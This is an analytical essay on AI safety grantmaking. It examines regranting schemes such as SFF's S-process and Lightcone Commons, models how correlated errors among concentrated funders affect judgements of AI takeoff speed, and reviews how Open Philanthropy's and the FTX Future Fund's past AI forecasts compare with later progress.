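Whether regranting produces any variety depends on who gets the budgets. If one in ten qualified people expects a slow takeoff, ten regrantors chosen at random from that pool have a 65% chance of including at least one who does. The chance could be close to zero if a donor picks ten friends who formed their views together.

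Lightcone Commons lets donors give people similar budgets for immediate grants. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also allocates money to it, the first $10,000 of that money goes back into the grantor's budget. This lets good judges of projects make more grants, but it also favors grantors who anticipate the evaluators' taste, because those who back projects the evaluators dislike run out of money. A donor who wanted the grantors to hedge against the evaluators' errors would have to refill the grantors' budgets whatever the evaluators thought.

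In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries about a different kind of regranting, in which busy new donors give large sums to cautious, bureaucratic organizations that make "correlated mistakes". He hopes that using many individual evaluators will avoid this problem. It will do so only if their mistakes are less correlated than those of a large organization's staff. Mowshowitz has been an SFF recommender four times and an evaluator for Lightcone Commons.

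### Written scoring criteria

One writer, in a seven-part forum series on AI governance grantmaking, recommended something much more conventional. The writer had a personal stake in the subject, having built an advocacy group without learning what results its donors expected. The writer looked at the careers of grantmakers at five large AI safety funders, including Open Philanthropy and SFF, and found nobody who had made grants outside the effective altruism movement. The writer also concluded that these funders judged most AI governance applications without formal criteria. The funders received a draft a week before publication, and several people offered corrections, but none changed this conclusion.

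The proposed model came from grants for homelessness services, which the writer had helped to run for five years. Applicants knew in advance how they would be scored. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for raising their incomes. Independent judges rated whatever the organizers couldn't count, and the organizers averaged the ratings and published the results. The writer wanted AI grantmakers to be free to depart from the points after explaining why in writing.

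Criteria like these would make some assumptions about takeoff visible. If a funder gave 20 points out of 100 to projects that would produce results within a year, critics could see that it was favouring work suited to a fast takeoff and ask why. At present they have to infer this from a list of grants.

But published criteria could also make proposals more alike. Averaging the judges' scores would favour applicants that everyone finds acceptable, as in the model-testing example. AI governance also has no measure of success comparable to counting apartments. The writer acknowledged that funders get very little feedback, because nobody can observe whether a paper has made a catastrophe less likely. A funder using a rubric could therefore apply one mistaken belief more consistently across all its grants.

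A funder could avoid some of these problems by scoring every proposal twice, once assuming a six-month takeoff and once assuming a six-year one, and funding the best from each list. Applicants would gain less from guessing the funder's view.

### If part-timers can do it, why is there a shortage?

In May 2026, a commenter who had sometimes worked as an SFF recommender challenged Muehlhauser's appeal for more grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. The commenter pointed out that SFF brings in people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to organizations that seem good and short of money. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and that if grantmaking is too hard for short-term recruits, SFF is doing harm and should stop. The commenter named Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell as organizations that could each use another $10 million.

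Muehlhauser didn't discuss the five organizations individually, but he gave several reasons why a good organization might still have a funding gap, besides its wish for varied funding. Its next project might fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, it might have found a use for more money soon after its last grant, or it might be waiting for someone to have time to assess it. Some apparent gaps might not exist, because news of a large grant hadn't spread yet. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five, mostly within the past year.

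His main answer was that the new staff would do a different job. They would probably spend most of their time working out what the field lacked, designing an organization to supply it and finding a founder. This takes far more time and background knowledge than responding to applications, which was how SFF made nearly all of its grants, as far as he knew. He also cited private information about some of SFF's grantees. Another commenter sensibly suggested that he tell SFF which of his reasons applied to which applicants.

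SFF's results partly support him. In 2025 its recommenders allocated $1.1 million to Palisade, $783,000 to Tarbell, $548,000 to METR and $289,000 to MATS. Finding a good use for sums like these is easier than deciding whether an organization can absorb another $10 million.

The part-time model was also under strain by 2026. Mowshowitz reports that SFF expected 30 hours of work from each recommender and had over 200 applications in the round, which allows at most nine minutes per application, even without meetings. Mowshowitz often spent far longer and still thought the process was "clearly breaking down". The main round eventually distributed $63 million. If all twelve planned recommenders had worked only the expected hours, they would have directed about $175,000 per hour of work.

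Mowshowitz would still have been happy to see the same choices get vastly more money, which supports the challenger. Part-time recommenders could probably help Coefficient Giving with renewals and ordinary applications, leaving its staff more time to create new organizations. Nobody in the exchange produced evidence that either group's grants had achieved more.

The S-process can give a recommender with a dissenting view of takeoff control over part of the budget, but that helps only if there is a suitable project to fund. If nobody has started a project for a slow takeoff, a recommender who wants one has to fund the nearest substitute. Creating the missing organization falls to full-time grantmakers, so whether it gets created depends mostly on their own beliefs about takeoff.

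### Who chooses the choosers

SFF draws up its list of recommenders with its donors. At Lightcone Commons, Habryka selects the evaluators unless a donor brings one. Habryka says Tallinn has a record of recruiting people who disagree with each other, but the same names recur. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six recommenders, three of whom returned in 2025. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, were both SFF recommenders in 2025 and evaluators for Lightcone Commons in 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was also among the seven evaluators Habryka had confirmed for the first round.

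A new procedure may change less than its designers hope if the same people run it. *Closing the LTFF*, on the end of the Long-Term Future Fund, attributes that fund's track record mostly to the judgement of particular people. The fund's managers plan to give about a quarter of the remaining money to the successor fund and spend the rest through Lightcone Commons. Still, returning recommenders need less time to learn the process, and familiar names don't prove that the evaluators agree about takeoff.

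Different people can also depend on the same evidence. Yafah Edelman, another of the seven, is chief strategy officer at Epoch AI. Her expertise should improve the evaluators' discussions, but it won't protect them from a flaw in Epoch's data. All evaluators at Lightcone Commons can use the same AI tools and read each other's comments, and they see star ratings from the platform's staff before they read an application. Sharing information reduces the unilateralist's curse, but it makes the evaluators' errors more alike. Asking evaluators to record a takeoff forecast before they saw anyone else's would preserve some independence and show donors whether the evaluators' views differed.

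Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2% of the money they direct, so one who directs $5 million earns $100,000. Donors decide whom to trust partly by reading the evaluators' opinions, so an evaluator who tells donors they are wrong about takeoff may earn less than one who agrees with them.

Donors make the final decision. In 2023, before that year's second S-process round ended, Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The recommenders' figure was $223,000. Donors at Lightcone Commons can change their allocations or withdraw until everyone approves the final list. They then have two months to pay, and Habryka bars those who don't from future rounds. This freedom lets donors stop a dangerous grant, but it also lets them cancel grants that would have protected the field if their beliefs were wrong. To hedge, a donor could promise a fixed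 share of the budget to a recommender with a different view of takeoff before seeing what that person wanted to fund. The donor would keep a veto only for projects that might do harm.

SFF and the first round of Lightcone Commons together account for less than 5% of Manifund's estimate for AI safety philanthropy in 2026. If Coefficient Giving put a tenth of its $1 billion through a similar process, with recommenders it couldn't overrule on questions of takeoff, those recommenders would direct more money than SFF and the Lightcone Commons round combined.

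## Whether new funders would repeat the same errors

Funders who read the same forecasts, hire from the same groups and take the same advice can all misjudge takeoff in the same way. Sceptics of diversification therefore doubt that more donors would do much to protect AI safety from such errors. How much a new funder helps depends on its share of the money and on how closely its errors match other funders'. Manifund's lists give a rough idea of the shares, but nobody appears to have measured how closely the errors match.

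### A formula for shared error

One way to put numbers on the sceptics' argument is to treat the field's overall judgement of takeoff as an average of its funders' judgements, weighted by how much each one gives. Suppose every funder estimates how many years takeoff will last, and σ² is the variance of a funder's error, which measures how large such errors tend to be. The correlation ρ between two funders' errors is 1 if they always err together, and 0 if one funder's error gives no clue to the other's. If all funders are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of the field's judgement is

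σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)*H*]

where *H* is the Herfindahl index. Each funder's own variance counts in proportion to the square of its share, and the squared shares add up to *H*. The remaining weight, 1 − *H*, falls on pairs of different funders, and each pair contributes ρσ². *Dependency Network-Based Portfolio Design* (2025) derives the same kind of expression as a ceiling on the risk of an investment portfolio.

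On Manifund's July figures, funder concentration (*H*) fell from 0.60 in 2025 to 0.40 in 2026. If the correlation between funders' errors (ρ) is 0.8, this lowers the variance of the field's error only from 0.92σ² to 0.88σ², where σ² is the variance of a single funder's error. If ρ is 0.2, the variance falls from 0.68σ² to 0.52σ². If a single funder's typical error is two years, the field's typical error shrinks by about two weeks when ρ is 0.8 and about two and a half months when ρ is 0.2.

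The table gives the variance in multiples of σ². It includes the more complete November index for 2026 (0.33) and the limit for a very large number of small funders.

| Correlation between funders' errors | *H* = 0.60 | *H* = 0.40 | *H* = 0.33 | *H* close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Adding funders can't reduce the variance below ρσ². With a correlation of 0.8, an unlimited number of funders would reduce it only as much as 1.25 independent ones would. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same limit, 1/ρ, for how much a large panel of experts can improve on one of them.

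Most of the possible gain also comes from the first few added funders. Under the equal-share version of the formula in *Diversification Across Predictors* (2026), with ρ at 0.8, a second funder lowers the variance by 0.10σ², a third by 0.03σ² and a tenth by 0.002σ². Similarly, in experiments reported in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, even pairs of judges were more accurate than individuals, but adding judges beyond 20 made very little difference.

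If ρ is high, reducing it helps more than reducing *H*. With *H* at 0.33 and ρ at 0.8, for example, lowering ρ by 0.1 reduces the variance more than three times as much as lowering *H* by 0.1. Paying existing funders' staff to form their views separately could therefore protect the field more than founding another like-minded funder.

The formula assumes that new funders are as accurate as the old one, which may be too optimistic for an inexperienced foundation. A newcomer can be somewhat less accurate without making the field's judgement worse, and the margin is larger if it thinks differently from the incumbent. Suppose a newcomer takes over half of a field that previously had one funder. If ρ is 0.8, the newcomer's typical error can be up to 11% larger than the incumbent's before the field's judgement gets worse. If ρ is 0.2, it can be up to 54% larger.

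Real funders probably also fall into clusters. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) shows that a group of near-identical experts is equivalent to a single expert, and that adding independent clusters tends to reduce error. If all the funders behind Manifund's $1.85 billion for 2026 had identical views, another $200 million from a donor who shared them would leave the variance unchanged. The same sum, about a tenth of the new total, would lower the variance by about 18% if it came from a donor with independent and equally accurate views.

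Averaging can't remove a bias that everyone shares. If every funder expects takeoff to last three years longer than it will, the field's average estimate will be three years too long, whatever the values of ρ and *H*.

### What shared error costs

A made-up example shows what such errors could cost. Suppose every grant prepares for either a fast takeoff or a slow one, and is useless if the other happens. In each case, the good done grows with the logarithm of the money spent preparing for it, so every doubling adds the same amount. A funder that gives fast takeoff a probability *p* and spends a share *x* of its budget on it can expect a benefit of

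*p* ln *x* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *x*)

plus a constant that depends on the size of the budget. This is highest when *x* equals *p*, so a funder who is 90% confident of a fast takeoff puts 90% of its money there.

The essay *tyranny of the epistemic majority* defends the same rule for betting and applies it to people who pool their money. One person with $100 thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and another with $100 thinks it has a 90% chance of landing tails. Under the rule, the first bets $20 on heads and the second bets $80 on tails, for a net bet of $60 on tails. A single person with $200 and the average of their beliefs would make the same bet. Funders who follow the rule likewise act together as one funder who holds the money-weighted average of their beliefs.

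If the right split is 50:50, the loss from giving one side a share *x* instead is −½ ln[4*x*(1 − *x*)]. The last column of the table shows the budget cut that would do equal damage.

| Funders' confidence in a fast takeoff | Field's money for fast takeoff | Loss | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder at 90% | 90% | 0.51 | 40% |
| Two equal funders at 90% and 80% | 85% | 0.34 | 29% |
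| Two equal funders at 90% and 70% | 80% | 0.22 | 20% |
| Two equal funders at 90% and 30% | 60% | 0.02 | 2% |

Newcomers at 70% and 30% are equally far from the right answer, but the one at 30% removes nearly all of the loss because its error partly cancels the incumbent's. A donor can therefore help protect the field without finding someone who is right about takeoff, since someone who is wrong in the opposite direction from the incumbent can help more than someone who is slightly less wrong in the same direction.

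The losses would be smaller in practice, because some work, such as testing models, helps in both kinds of takeoff. But philanthropy lacks a correction that betting has, because a foundation that is wrong about takeoff keeps its share of the field's money. When the coin in the essay lands heads, the person who expected heads has $120 and the one who expected tails has $20, so the better forecaster has more money for the next bet.

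### How a large funder can cancel a small one

In these examples, each funder divides its own money without reacting to the others. A large funder that cares about the whole field might look at what everyone else supports and adjust its grants to compensate.

In another made-up case, the field has 100 units of money. A large funder has 76 of them, which matches Coefficient Giving's share in 2025 by Manifund's July figures. It wants 70% of the field's money to go to work that assumes a fast takeoff. A small funder puts its 24 units into work that assumes a slow one.

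| What the large funder does | Its money for fast takeoff | Its money for slow takeoff | Field's split, fast to slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides its own money 70:30 | 53 | 23 | 53:47 |
| Adjusts so that the field's split is 70:30 | 70 | 6 | 70:30 |

By adjusting, the large funder gets the split it would have chosen with all 100 units. The small funder has paid for slow-takeoff projects that the large funder would otherwise have covered, so its hedge has no effect. If the right split is 50:50, the adjustment does as much harm as an 8% budget cut. The Herfindahl index is 0.64 whether or not the large funder adjusts.

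The large funder can fully offset the others' choices only if they put no more than 30 units into slow takeoff. Coefficient Giving's estimated share for 2026 is 54%. If every other funder put all its money into slow takeoff, a funder of that size could raise fast takeoff's share of the field's spending to at most 54%, by spending everything on it. Lower concentration therefore limits how much one funder can offset the others' choices, a benefit that the variance formula leaves out.

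GiveWell and Good Ventures faced the same problem with malaria nets and other global health charities. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) uses "funging" to mean waiting to see what individuals give and then filling the remaining gap. An individual's extra dollar then saves Good Ventures a dollar, so donors who understand this have a reason to give elsewhere. Matching each dollar would encourage individuals to give to these charities, but it would also let them decide where Good Ventures' money went. GiveWell chose "splitting" for 2015, recommending that Good Ventures give about $44.4 million, roughly half of the suitable gaps, regardless of what others did. That policy lasted a year, and from 2016 Good Ventures gave these charities an amount that didn't depend on the size of their gaps.

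The economist Nageeb Ali considered splitting defensible. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), he predicts that donors would eventually notice that funging had made their gifts pointless, though it might take them a couple of years. The conversation also covers a compromise in which the large funder pays half of a gap, waits for individuals to give, and then fills half of what remains, so that an individual's extra dollar would add 50 cents.

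Splitting works less well if unfilled gaps carry over to the next year, as one blogger pointed out. If the large funder pays half of each year's gap, a small donor's dollar saves it 50 cents the following year and 25 cents the year after that, for a total that eventually approaches the whole dollar. To protect a hedge across takeoff scenarios, a large funder would have to fix its own split for several years and keep to it even when others filled the gaps it cared about less.

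Coefficient Giving has published no target for takeoff, so there is no evidence that it cancels other funders' bets in this way. But Muehlhauser said Open Philanthropy had often declined projects because another funder was a better fit, which could unintentionally have a similar effect. Grantees' limits on how much they accept from one source have the opposite effect, because they draw Good Ventures' money towards what other funders support.

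A large funder can also cancel out a small donor's bet on timing. A small donor who expects transformative AI soon might pay for a project that a large funder would otherwise have covered, and the large funder then keeps its money for later, when it may be useless. One user of an online forum modelled this for global health and found that the small donor's gift might do only 55% as much good as it seemed to. A commenter pointed out that the model assumed a fast takeoff. Allowing for a slow takeoff raised the result by only about five percentage points, but the author replied that they had been so convinced of a fast takeoff that they hadn't thought about the alternative.

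### Similar staff

Evidence about ρ, the correlation between funders' errors, is indirect in AI safety. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) attributes correlated errors to common sources of information and similar forecasting methods. If funders hire people with similar backgrounds, follow the same advisers and read the same material, their errors are likely to be correlated.

The forum series that recommended written scoring criteria also provides the best evidence on hiring. In mid-2025, its writer used LinkedIn profiles and public biographies to classify the people who assessed AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. Fifteen had backgrounds mainly in academic-style research, and only one clearly had expertise in political advocacy. Another five were borderline, and ten had a little political experience. The writer counted each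 borderline case as half an advocate and half a researcher, and each person with a little political experience as 15% of an advocate. After some further adjustments, this came to the equivalent of 19 researchers and 5 advocates, or almost four to one.

The ratio depends heavily on those weights, since the clear cases alone give 15 to 1. The writer classified recent graduates as researchers, left out SFF's anonymous recommenders and included posts Longview hadn't yet filled. The writer's own advocacy group had also stopped operating after it failed to get enough money from these funders.

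The census is less informative about takeoff, mainly because it covers careers instead of beliefs. A research background may well make grantmakers favour research, as the writer argued, but one researcher can expect takeoff to last six months and another six years. The census is therefore good evidence that several funders might undervalue the same political project, but much weaker evidence that they would make the same mistake about takeoff.

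People also move between funders and grantees. By one account, a typical AI safety grantmaker has done research for a couple of years and then helped to build the field or run a small organization. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said that its managers stepped aside when an applicant was a romantic partner, and usually did so for employers, housemates and close friends. For other relationships, they normally only had to disclose the connection. Open Philanthropy warned in 2016 that relying on its network could leave decisions to an insulated group whose members reinforced one another's views.

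Such moves can spread beliefs, but they don't guarantee agreement. One Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker had worked at the writer's advocacy group until February 2024 and still thought political advocacy in general was unpromising.

### Shared advisers

Advice can connect funders more directly than hiring, because the adviser may choose the grants. By October 2025, Coefficient Giving was advising over 20 individual AI safety donors. It offers anyone who gives at least $250,000 a year a portfolio of recommended grants, updated quarterly or annually, and can introduce them to the pooled funds at Longview and AISTOF. In its annual letter for 2025, it reported that it had more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures.

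More donors may soon use Coefficient Giving's advice. Outside donors have been able to contribute to its funds since November 2025, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of executives at the AI company Anthropic and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for new AI wealth. Many of the new donors have little time. In *incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, someone who has worked with major donors writes that they mostly don't want pitches from individual charities and that some find them stressful.

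Following an adviser can be sensible for each donor and still bad for the field. Suppose 20 donors give equal amounts, each donor's errors have variance σ², and an adviser's errors have variance 0.5σ². Each donor improves by following the adviser, but if all 20 do so, the errors in their combined judgement also have variance 0.5σ². If they judged for themselves and their errors were independent, that variance would be 0.05σ².

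But new donors who work at the same few companies are unlikely to make independent errors. If their own errors had a correlation of 0.5, judging for themselves would give a variance of 0.53σ², slightly worse than following the adviser. Refusing advice therefore helps only if the donors can base their judgments on something different.

Coefficient Giving says it tailors its recommendations to each donor's interests. A donor who asked for projects suited to a slow takeoff would probably get some, but Coefficient Giving's staff would still decide which were good. Its referrals to Longview and AISTOF do more to reduce dependence on its judgement, because both make recommendations independently.

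Copying the first few new donors would be a poor substitute for consulting an adviser. *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions* models a group whose members decide at different times. In this model, even modest correlations in members' information can make a majority vote among the earliest deciders less accurate than one member chosen at random. If several AI company founders quickly back the same grantmaker, later donors may learn little more from their agreement than from the first founder's choice.

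### Common reading

Funders can make the same mistake without speaking to each other if they read the same things. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community where young researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving its "ideological island". Several funders also rely on Epoch AI's data, and the FTX Future Fund, which had its own money and staff, drew on Open Philanthropy's reports.

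A February 2026 survey gives some idea of how far opinion has converged. It covered 59 people at an invitation-only summit for leaders working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). They gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. One commenter contrasted this with a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the middle half of answers to a similar question ran from about 2045 to after 2120.

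The comparison has weaknesses. The questions differed, AI advanced quickly between the two surveys, and the summit's participants may have agreed because they were better informed. Both surveys also concern timelines, not takeoff. The summit's participants disagreed widely about danger, estimating the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100 at anywhere from 5% to 95%. Funders' errors could likewise be strongly correlated on one question and weakly correlated on another.

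The survey also led to a dispute about whether shared reading had influenced the answers. Some 73% of participants wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. A critic objected that prominent members of the community had argued for this in memos that the organizers had told participants to read. The organizer replied that participants' votes had soon determined which memos got attention, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. But nobody recorded participants' views before the memos circulated, so we can't tell from the survey how much the memos changed their minds.

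Reading one another's arguments can help funders as well as mislead them. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* reviews conflicting findings, in which exchanging estimates sometimes made groups more accurate and sometimes led to herding and systematic bias. A funder that never read its peers' work would stay independent but miss their corrections.

### Separate organizations with similar people

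Defenders of diversification reply that separate organizations can make different grants even if their staff are alike. Lewars expects new funders to take the opposite side of "60:40 calls", where the evidence only slightly favours one choice.

Suppose ten grantmakers each have $10 million. Six expect a slow takeoff and four expect a fast one. If they work in one organization that follows its majority, all $100 million goes to preparing for a slow takeoff. If they instead split at random into two organizations of five, and each follows its own majority, there is a 52% chance that one organization will have a majority expecting a fast takeoff. In that case, $50 million would go to preparing for a fast takeoff, even though no grantmaker had changed their mind.

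This works only because the organizations follow their majorities. An organization that divided its money in line with its staff's beliefs would spend $40 million on fast takeoff, and splitting the organization in two would not change that total. *tyranny of the epistemic majority* makes the same point about betting, that group boundaries matter under majority rule but not under proportional representation. Lewars's argument is therefore strongest for funders that back their best guess and weakest for those that already hedge well internally.

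The clearest real example of funders diverging is AISTOF's head start on Open Philanthropy in funding technical safety research. This is evidence that funders' errors are not perfectly correlated, but it doesn't show how low the correlation is. The two funders also differed over how useful technical research had become, not over how long takeoff would last.

Funders from other traditions would probably make errors that are less correlated with those of existing funders. For example, Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes an effort to build fundamental rights into the way people design, use and govern AI. But a funder with such aims may have no reason to support projects that depend on takeoff speed. Its money would lower the Herfindahl index without adding a bet on either fast or slow takeoff.

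### Measuring the correlation

*Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* describes a way to measure ρ. The researchers drew two judges at random, calculated how far above or below the truth each judge's answers to 40 questions were, and correlated the two sets of errors. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

Takeoff will happen at most once, so funders would need to forecast many smaller developments that bear on its speed. They could predict how much AI tools will speed up a typical research project in the next year, or how many months will pass between an AI system completing week-long tasks and one completing month-long tasks. Each grantmaker would have to record an answer before discussing it with anyone. Comparing the forecasts of pairs of grantmakers within Coefficient Giving with those of pairs from different funders would show how much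 independence separate organizations add.

Forty questions would give only a rough estimate of the correlation between two funders' errors. If the correlation in the sample were 0.5, the true value, ρ, could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. With *H* at 0.33, that range corresponds to variances between 0.46σ² and 0.80σ². Two hundred questions would narrow the range for ρ to about 0.4 to 0.6, provided the questions were reasonably unrelated.

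The correlation would also not detect a constant bias. If two funders were always exactly three years too late, subtracting each one's average error would leave nothing to correlate. Researchers would have to report the average error as well.

Grant decisions are easier to collect but harder to interpret. SFF already publishes how much its tracks recommend for each applicant, and other funders could compare their scores for applications they had in common. Agreement wouldn't prove shared error, because two good judges should both like a good project. To tell shared error from good judgment, funders would have to write down what they expected each project to achieve under fast and slow takeoff, then check the parts of those predictions that can be tested before takeoff.

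## What the large funders forecast and what happened

Old forecasts provide a rough check on how similar funders' errors are. Open Philanthropy published its main forecast of transformative AI in 2020, and the FTX Future Fund published its own numbers in 2022, citing Open Philanthropy's reports. Both funders now seem to have predicted transformative AI too late. Both said much less about takeoff than about when transformative AI would arrive.

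### The biological anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating how much computation developers would need to train it and how fast the amount they could afford was growing. The forecast was the date when they would be able to afford enough.

Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so Cotra made several guesses based on biology and called them anchors. Some started from the capacity of a human brain and differed in how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another was the total computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She combined the guesses in a weighted average. She then projected developers' spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms to estimate how quickly the computation developers could afford would grow.

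Epoch AI lists her model's median date for transformative AI as 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031. Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He explained why in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, draws on a check of Cotra's inputs against data from 2020 to 2025. She came close on spending and the price of computing. Her large mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they became about three times as efficient each year. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she forecast that effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

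The anchors averaged out to roughly a trillion times the computation behind the best model of 2020. At 3.6-fold growth, a trillionfold increase takes about 22 years. At 10.7-fold growth it takes about 12. (Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow in later decades.)

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimize for something nobody has built yet. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already made the simple improvements. Even the study's rate would have given growth of only about 4.7-fold a year, less than half the actual rate.

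Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her personal median for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040, and put the chance of it by 2030 at 15%. Within two years of her original forecast, outsiders could see its weak point. A commenter on the update asked whether she still thought algorithmic efficiency doubled only every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested that it doubled every year.

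### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), modeled takeoff by projecting spending, hardware and algorithms, as Cotra had. It added a feedback loop in which AI does a growing share of the research that improves chips and algorithms.

Davidson guessed that going from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute. The model's median estimate for this transition was three years, which is longer than a fast takeoff.

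The model's median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043. It shared Cotra's error about algorithms, and with corrected inputs the date becomes 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten. The same error affects takeoff speed. Without help from AI, a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute takes 7.2 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 3.9 years at 10.7-fold growth. One error could therefore have led a funder that relied on both reports to expect transformative AI too late and takeoff too slow. The claim about takeoff is still conjecture, because the figure of 10,000 was a guess and growth could slow before takeoff begins.

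### The Future Fund's prize

In September 2022 the Future Fund offered large prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. It thought there was a real possibility that its AI work was a "misguided sideshow", that it should focus even more on AI, or that it was working on the wrong aspects of the problem. A change of view would affect how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

The announcement gave Beckstead's current positions on three questions and the thresholds that would win a prize. His positions didn't necessarily represent his team's. He defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

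| Question | Position | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |
| Catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

An entry would earn $500,000 for moving one of the fund's positions to a set threshold, or $1.5 million for moving the 2043 estimate or the catastrophe estimate below 3% or above 75%. A panel of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on shorter-term questions, could award smaller prizes if it thought the fund had unfairly passed over an entry. FTX failed before the deadline.

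None of the three questions was about takeoff. Proof that takeoff would last six months instead of six years could have won a large prize only if it also changed the estimated date or danger of AGI.

Beckstead wrote that he was "heavily citing reports from Open Philanthropy" because he thought they were very good and knew them well. He used Carlsmith's analysis to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and Cotra's and Davidson's work to estimate when advanced AI would arrive. This is the clearest documented case of one large AI safety funder basing its view on another's research.

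But Beckstead's estimate was lower than Cotra's model implied. A straight line between the model's probabilities for 2030 and 2050 gives about 33% by 2043, and Beckstead chose 20%. Cotra's personal median had by then moved to 2040, which implies a chance above 50% by 2043, already beyond the 45% threshold. Beckstead mentioned that her timelines had become shorter but kept his estimate at 20%. The two funders made similar errors because they read the same reports, but Beckstead's own judgement made his error larger.

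### What other forecasters expected

Epoch AI's 2023 comparison of forecasts suggests that some outsiders knew better than the funders at the time, which would make the funders' errors more worrying. Definitions differ between rows of the comparison, so small differences mean little.

| Forecast | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 model | 8% | 47% | 2052 |
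| Cotra's own view, 2022 | 15% | 60% | 2040 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 2059 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | 29% | 63% | 2039 |
| Samotsvety, a group of forecasters | 28% | 60% | 2043 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) drew on people further removed from the large funders. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), 169 forecasters, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, spent four months of 2022 on questions about catastrophic risks, in four stages of forecasting and deliberation.

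The superforecasters expected far less from AI than Open Philanthropy did. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) compares the two forecasts for the cost of the most expensive training run. The superforecasters expected $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050, while Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025. The superforecasters also gave AI about a 5% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI won gold that year.

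A new funder in 2022 that took its view of AI from the tournament's superforecasters would have been independent of Open Philanthropy but probably even further from the truth. The better forecasts came from Metaculus, which, as another commenter pointed out, attracts a disproportionate number of people who already worry about AI risk or work in AI. This weakens the idea that AI safety's insularity caused its funders' mistake about timelines, although insularity could still cause other mistakes.

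### The score so far

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well.

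In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel made. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

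Not all forecasts were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey from around the end of 2024. Its median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The survey was also close on most other tests, but it was 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, as Todd acknowledges.

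Cotra defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20–30% a year. Nothing like that has happened, so her 2052 median hasn't been proven wrong. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post still thought about 2050 was reasonable under this definition, and had a personal median of around 2045. But the model's estimate of algorithmic progress was wrong, as were many people's forecasts of intermediate steps. On the parts of the timelines that can be scored so far, both funders' forecasts were too late.

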